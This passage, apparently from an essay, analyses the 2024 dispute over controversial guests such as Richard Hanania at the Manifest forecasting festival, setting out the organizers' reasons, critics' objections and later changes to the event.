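Chen gave three reasons for inviting Hanania. He took the first, "Rule thinkers in, not out", from an essay by Scott Alexander, which argues for judging thinkers by their best contributions because listeners can ignore the rest. Chen said he had invited Hanania mainly because he supported forecasting. Hanania had promoted prediction markets and had worked with Manifold on a forecasting tournament. Afterwards Hanania examined whether the best forecasters leaned left or right, and Chen found his analysis even-handed.

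The second reason was that people deserve second chances. Hanania had publicly denounced his past views. Chen said he had held "radioactive opinions" himself and was grateful to the friends who had criticized him and kept working with him.

Third, Chen argued that prediction markets give people a place to disagree productively. Manifold hosts content that its staff strongly disagree with, and he thought its conference should do the same.

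This third argument is the weakest. People who are wrong on a market lose money, and other traders can profit from their mistakes without meeting them. Nobody loses money for being wrong at a festival, and people come partly for the company. Chen accepted some of this, writing that physical safety matters at an in-person event and that he would expel people if he had to.

He also hoped that meeting in person would make people more decent to each other than online. There is a little evidence that this happened with Hanania. Rachel Weinberg recalled him saying after the 2023 festival that his "mind had been opened" by talking to some trans women there. Nathan Young, who had argued that year against giving Hanania top billing, saw less overt racism from him over the following year, but still did not want him as a "lauded speaker".

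Chen told the speaker that they could do more for their own views by attending. "Imagine if the only speakers in attendance were those who agreed with Hanania!" he wrote. That is a fair reason for a critic to stay. But when critics leave, the event can end up as Chen described, and by the following spring the organizers were worried about this.

### Chen's reasons in 2024

Chen posted *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* on 18 June 2024, two days after the Guardian article. Since he had invited most of the special guests, he told angry readers to "get mad at me" and not at the other organizers, the venue or the guests. He had looked for notable people who had something interesting to share, who would enjoy Manifest, and whom many attendees would enjoy hearing. His reasons for the disputed guests were:

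- Hanania had supported prediction markets, and had written to the CFTC in defence of Kalshi.
- Simone and Malcolm Collins had written books that Chen enjoyed, on subjects such as dating and governance, and were energetic speakers. Chen shares their view that the world would be better with more children in it.
- Jonathan Anomaly had impressed Chen with a talk on polygenic embryo screening, which Chen had not realized might be close to practical use.
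- Brian Chau could explain accelerationism and debate Holly Elmore. Chen had invited him a few days before Chau launched his advocacy group, and was also interested in his past as an organizer of a university EA group.
- Stephen Grugett had invited Stephen Hsu and Razib Khan. Chen knew less about their work but had enjoyed his dealings with them.

Chen stood behind every invitation, though he did not endorse everything his guests believed. He found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful" and would not have invited him if he had known him only from Twitter. But he thought it mattered much more whether a speaker had something to add than whether they had "no skeletons in their closet".

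He also said the festival had two community contacts, full-time guards at the entrance, and a short list of people whom staff would turn away because of past misconduct. These precautions help against threats and harassment but do less for someone who feels unwelcome because of what other guests believe. The anonymous reviewer pointed out that such a person might hesitate to complain to staff whose colleagues had invited those guests, and suggested an anonymous form. Chen thought something like that might make sense.

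A couple of months before the festival, the organizers Chen, Weinberg and Saul Munn discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen feared "evaporative cooling", in which provocative guests drive reasonable people away and the remaining crowd becomes more provocative. So he looked for gracious guests such as Katja Grace to balance the list, and he later wrote that he could have done more.

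In the comments on the anonymous review, first titled *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, Munn said the guest list was about 5% "too edgy". He had wanted more guests with no connection to arguments about race, but several of those he invited, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, could not come. He said he would correct the balance by choosing speakers who better matched the organizers' interests, not by trying to make the event inoffensive. He also accepted that if organizers invite edgy speakers and edgy people then buy tickets, the organizers are partly responsible for the result.

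Weinberg conceded more, writing that she could defend inviting any one of the controversial speakers but that "the concentration of the edgy people was weirdly high". She thought a few early invitations had made Manifest look like an event for such people, which made others like them more likely to accept. Applying Chen's criteria would not have revealed this imbalance, because they assess each guest separately.

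### Were the guests there for forecasting?

Hanania had the clearest claim to relevance. One right-leaning commenter on Chen's post called him and Robin Hanson the leading advocates of prediction markets on the right, and thought their support would help build a bipartisan coalition. Another doubted Hanania could win over conservatives, since he so often expresses contempt for them.

TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer and himself a special guest in 2024, made the fullest case for inviting Hanania. He wrote in the discussion of *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* that Hanania "unquestionably belongs" at a prediction market conference because he defends the markets in public. He also valued that Hanania criticizes his mostly right-wing audience when it departs from reality, has written against factory farming, and hosted a podcast episode where TracingWoodgrains discussed his own sexuality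 and leaving Mormonism. He argued that while critics think Hanania brings far-right ideas into the mainstream, the far right sees him as promoting open borders and concern for animals. He did not defend all of Hanania's work, and agreed that Hanania is often deliberately provocative and says offensive things about race.

Some other guests are harder to defend on grounds of relevance. One commenter on the anonymous review wrote that several speakers had only a tenuous connection with the festival's subjects, while Manifest had made little use of fields such as statistics, actuarial studies and safety engineering. The commenter guessed that some of the organizers had a particular interest in the controversial crowd. Chen's own account suggests, more simply, that he invited people whose books, newsletters or talks he had enjoyed. Choosing guests this way isn't evidence of sympathy for race science,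 though it doesn't test their expertise in forecasting.

Munn answered that Manifest is only "nominally" about prediction markets and also covers whatever their fans are interested in. This would justify a talk on embryo screening, as well as the off-topic talk that TracingWoodgrains gave. But Rubi Hudson, who works on prediction science, pointed out that this answer weakens the defence of Hanania. People will put up with an objectionable colleague at a specialist conference because both are there for the subject, but they are much less willing to do so at an event they attend for the company. Chen had compared Manifest to "a scaled up house party", and Hudson thought this made matters worse because it implied that the organizers had invited Hanania as someone fun to spend time with.

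The two defences are therefore in tension. If Manifest is mainly about forecasting, it has little reason to invite some of the disputed guests, but if it is mainly about good company, an invitation looks more like approval of the person.

Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, added that forecasting is a young field, so the guest list of one of its main events influences how it develops. Chen agreed that invitations had consequences, but said he was trying to build "the Manifest community" more than the field of forecasting.

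### The people who stay away

Peter Wildeford, the professional forecaster who stays away because of guests like Hanania, argued with the organizers in the comments on Chen's post. Weinberg said they would value having him there. Chen replied that Manifest was a big tent where people could talk only about forecasting if they wanted. Wildeford took this to mean that he should "just let the racists be racists", though he later apologized for reading Chen uncharitably.

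Adding gracious guests would not bring Wildeford back, because he does not want to "balance out" anyone. Hudson explained that this reaction is common because people care about how many racists are present rather than their share of the guests. This is because people's friends may take attendance as a sign that they find those guests acceptable. Chen asked whether society would be better off if people treated attendance that way. Hudson thought it depended on how abhorrent the views were and how closely the event kept to its subject.

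Wildeford first wrote that Hanania considers using they/them pronouns worse than committing genocide. Other commenters pointed out that, despite its title, the essay Wildeford had in mind is one in which Hanania asks why he gets angrier about pronouns than about genocide, and calls such priorities "deranged". Wildeford withdrew the example and relied instead on Hanania's tweet about "animals", a word that could refer to Black people or to criminals.

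Commenters also disagreed about the tweet. Kaufman suspected that its ambiguity was deliberate. He argued that someone who wants to widen what people can say in public can write a sentence with two meanings and retreat to the innocent one when challenged. Cullen thought that a former white nationalist must know how racists will read such words and has not earned a charitable reading. Buck was 75% confident that Hanania did not mean Black people. Young had been about 95% sure that most people read the tweet as racist. He lowered this to about 60% after a few people told him they hadn't read it that way, and he offered Hanania a partial apology.

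This dispute gives some support to the view of Richard Ngo, who had attended LessOnline, that communities should avoid such arguments by letting organizers invite whom they like. Ngo wrote that taboos tend to expand, because appealing to them is an easy way to win an argument, and that enforcing them drives away original thinkers. He expected Manifest to treat a left-wing guest with offensive views about Jews the same way it treated Hanania.

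Organizers who decline to judge a guest's words still affect who else comes. A critic called David T said, "You don't pick truth when you pick your speaker lineup, you pick your audience." But the right-leaning commenter who praised Hanania said that excluding people like him would make many on the right "extremely uncomfortable". So some people will stay away whatever the organizers do.

### Beliefs about other people in the room

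Ben Millwood objected to the word "controversial". In the comments on *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets*, he wrote that nobody would mind a speaker with disputed views on quantum mechanics or nuclear energy. He argued that racism and transphobia are a problem because they are beliefs about people who are taking part in the discussion or might want to, and he called such beliefs "exclusionary".

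Hanania blames civil rights law for "woke" institutions. Isa, a Black attendee, was willing to discuss criticisms of that law but called it "the reason why I have basic rights". Some attendees have much more to lose than others in a debate about the law, even though it applies to everyone.

One commenter replied that the concept was incoherent, because whether a belief puts someone off depends on the listener too. Some anti-nuclear activists would avoid an event with a speaker who supported nuclear power. Ozzie Gooen similarly suggested that a talk on how to defend Taiwan might make Chinese nationalists feel excluded. Millwood answered that he meant beliefs about the participants themselves, and that most heated disagreements don't involve such beliefs.

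Jonathan Paulson replied that the people with exclusionary beliefs were the ones who wanted to exclude others. Millwood would rather exclude people for their beliefs and actions than for their genes. Paulson agreed, but said nobody had proposed keeping anyone out of Manifest because of their genes.

Ben Stewart proposed a thought experiment in which Alice believes that people called Bob are evil aliens whom she should attack on sight. His opponent accepted that organizers could ban her, but said it would be for the crime she might commit, not for her belief. Kaufman then proposed a better test, in which Alice thinks that people called Bob don't matter morally, but the organizers trust her to obey the law and treat Bob with respect. Bob is in no physical danger, but he still has a good reason to stay at home.

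Millwood's distinction explains why a guest can do harm without breaking any rule of conduct. It fits Hanania's tweet, on the hostile reading, much better than it fits a talk on how parents might choose among their own embryos. It also doesn't settle what organizers should do about Alice, who might want to buy a ticket or might receive an invitation.

### Selling a ticket or advertising a guest

Munn stressed that Manifest was open to almost anyone. About four-fifths of attendees had simply bought a ticket, and he would have admitted Curtis Yarvin on the same terms. He said he would also let in the strongest defender of animal suffering, although he considers that suffering an atrocity and gives to animal charities.

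Lukas Finnveden accepted open ticket sales but objected to some of the people the organizers listed as special guests. Hanania gave no talk in 2024, so leaving him off the list would not have stopped him from saying anything. By listing him, Finnveden argued, the organizers told the public that they thought he was "cool" and that his presence was a reason to come. He wanted the organizers to stop listing people who rudely seek out controversy, but still let those people buy tickets like everyone else.

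Chen replied in the discussion of *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* that he did not consider the distinction between speakers and special guests major. He confirmed, though, that special guests received benefits. They got a different-coloured badge and an invitation to a Saturday dinner, and 10 to 15 of them received help with travel or housing. Most had free tickets, although some, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Katja Grace, had already paid for theirs.

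Weinberg had thought about leaving some of the controversial guests off the website, but worried that hiding people the organizers had invited would be dishonest. Finnveden's proposal avoids this problem because the organizers would not have invited them. Its drawback is that some people come only if someone asks them. TracingWoodgrains, for instance, had no particular focus on prediction markets and came because Munn invited him.

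Finnveden's distinction is the most practical of the critics' suggestions. It would have met many of the objections to Hanania without anyone having to police attendees' beliefs. Wildeford said he would not attend events that gave Hanania a platform, so the distinction would not have satisfied him if he regarded an ordinary ticket as a platform too.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the venue, left these choices to the organizers. He said that Manifest's team had repeatedly stressed how much it would hurt them if Lightcone limited attendance, and he thought it reasonable for a paying client to ask Lightcone not to. He had no strong view on Hanania and thought it plausible that Manifest should exclude him. He defended Chau's invitation, arguing that people who represent an opposing camp in a debate should have something like "diplomatic immunity". He also thought Manifest could be a conference for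 people comfortable with strong disagreement, if it made this clear in advance.

In 2024 the organizers had to improvise when deciding whom to turn away. Michael Vassar, whom the reviewer called an "excommunicated" rationalist, bought a ticket to Summer Camp, but staff refunded it and told him not to come. Munn then decided that Vassar could attend Manifest if he bought a ticket, but he never did. Munn said he had made the decision alone and under stress, after an hour or two of research, and was "quite unsure" that it was right.

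A commenter called Ebenezer Dukakis proposed that the organizers avoid such decisions by publishing their rules in advance and having a panel of three people, one each from the left, right and centre, apply them. Dukakis thought that Hanania's tweet broke a norm that could be written down, and that excluding him under a written rule would cause less resentment than excluding him for being unpopular. Millwood doubted that any panel could foresee every problem, and said that organizers sometimes learn from public anger that they have made a mistake.

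### What the organizers did next

Chen said the Guardian article had not bothered him much, but that the anonymous review had led to "some soul-searching". He thought Manifest might already be "a bit beyond the line", and expected the team to try much harder next time to bring in "the kindest and most wholesome people we know". Weinberg also wanted to move the event away from people who shock for effect. Neither promised to stop inviting any particular person.

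The 2025 guest list kept several well-known names from 2024, including Nate Silver and Joe Carlsmith, and added people from AI companies. Carlsmith is one of the gracious guests Chen had in mind, so his return fits what Chen had said he would do. But it is weak evidence of a change, since he was also a guest in 2024.

Guest lists are an incomplete guide to the organizers' policy. In 2024 they gave free tickets to many people they did not list. Someone missing from a later list may likewise have been invited but not listed, or may have been too busy to attend.

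The 2026 announcement promised "well-curated attendees", a change of tone from 2024, when Chen said that Manifest differed from EA Global in being open by default, with no application process. The phrase could mean that the organizers now screen attendees, or only that they take more care over whom they encourage to come. The announcement also promised "clear community guidelines", which are closer to what Dukakis had asked for. But an event of this size has ordinary reasons to want both, and the organizers may not have had the 2024 dispute in mind.
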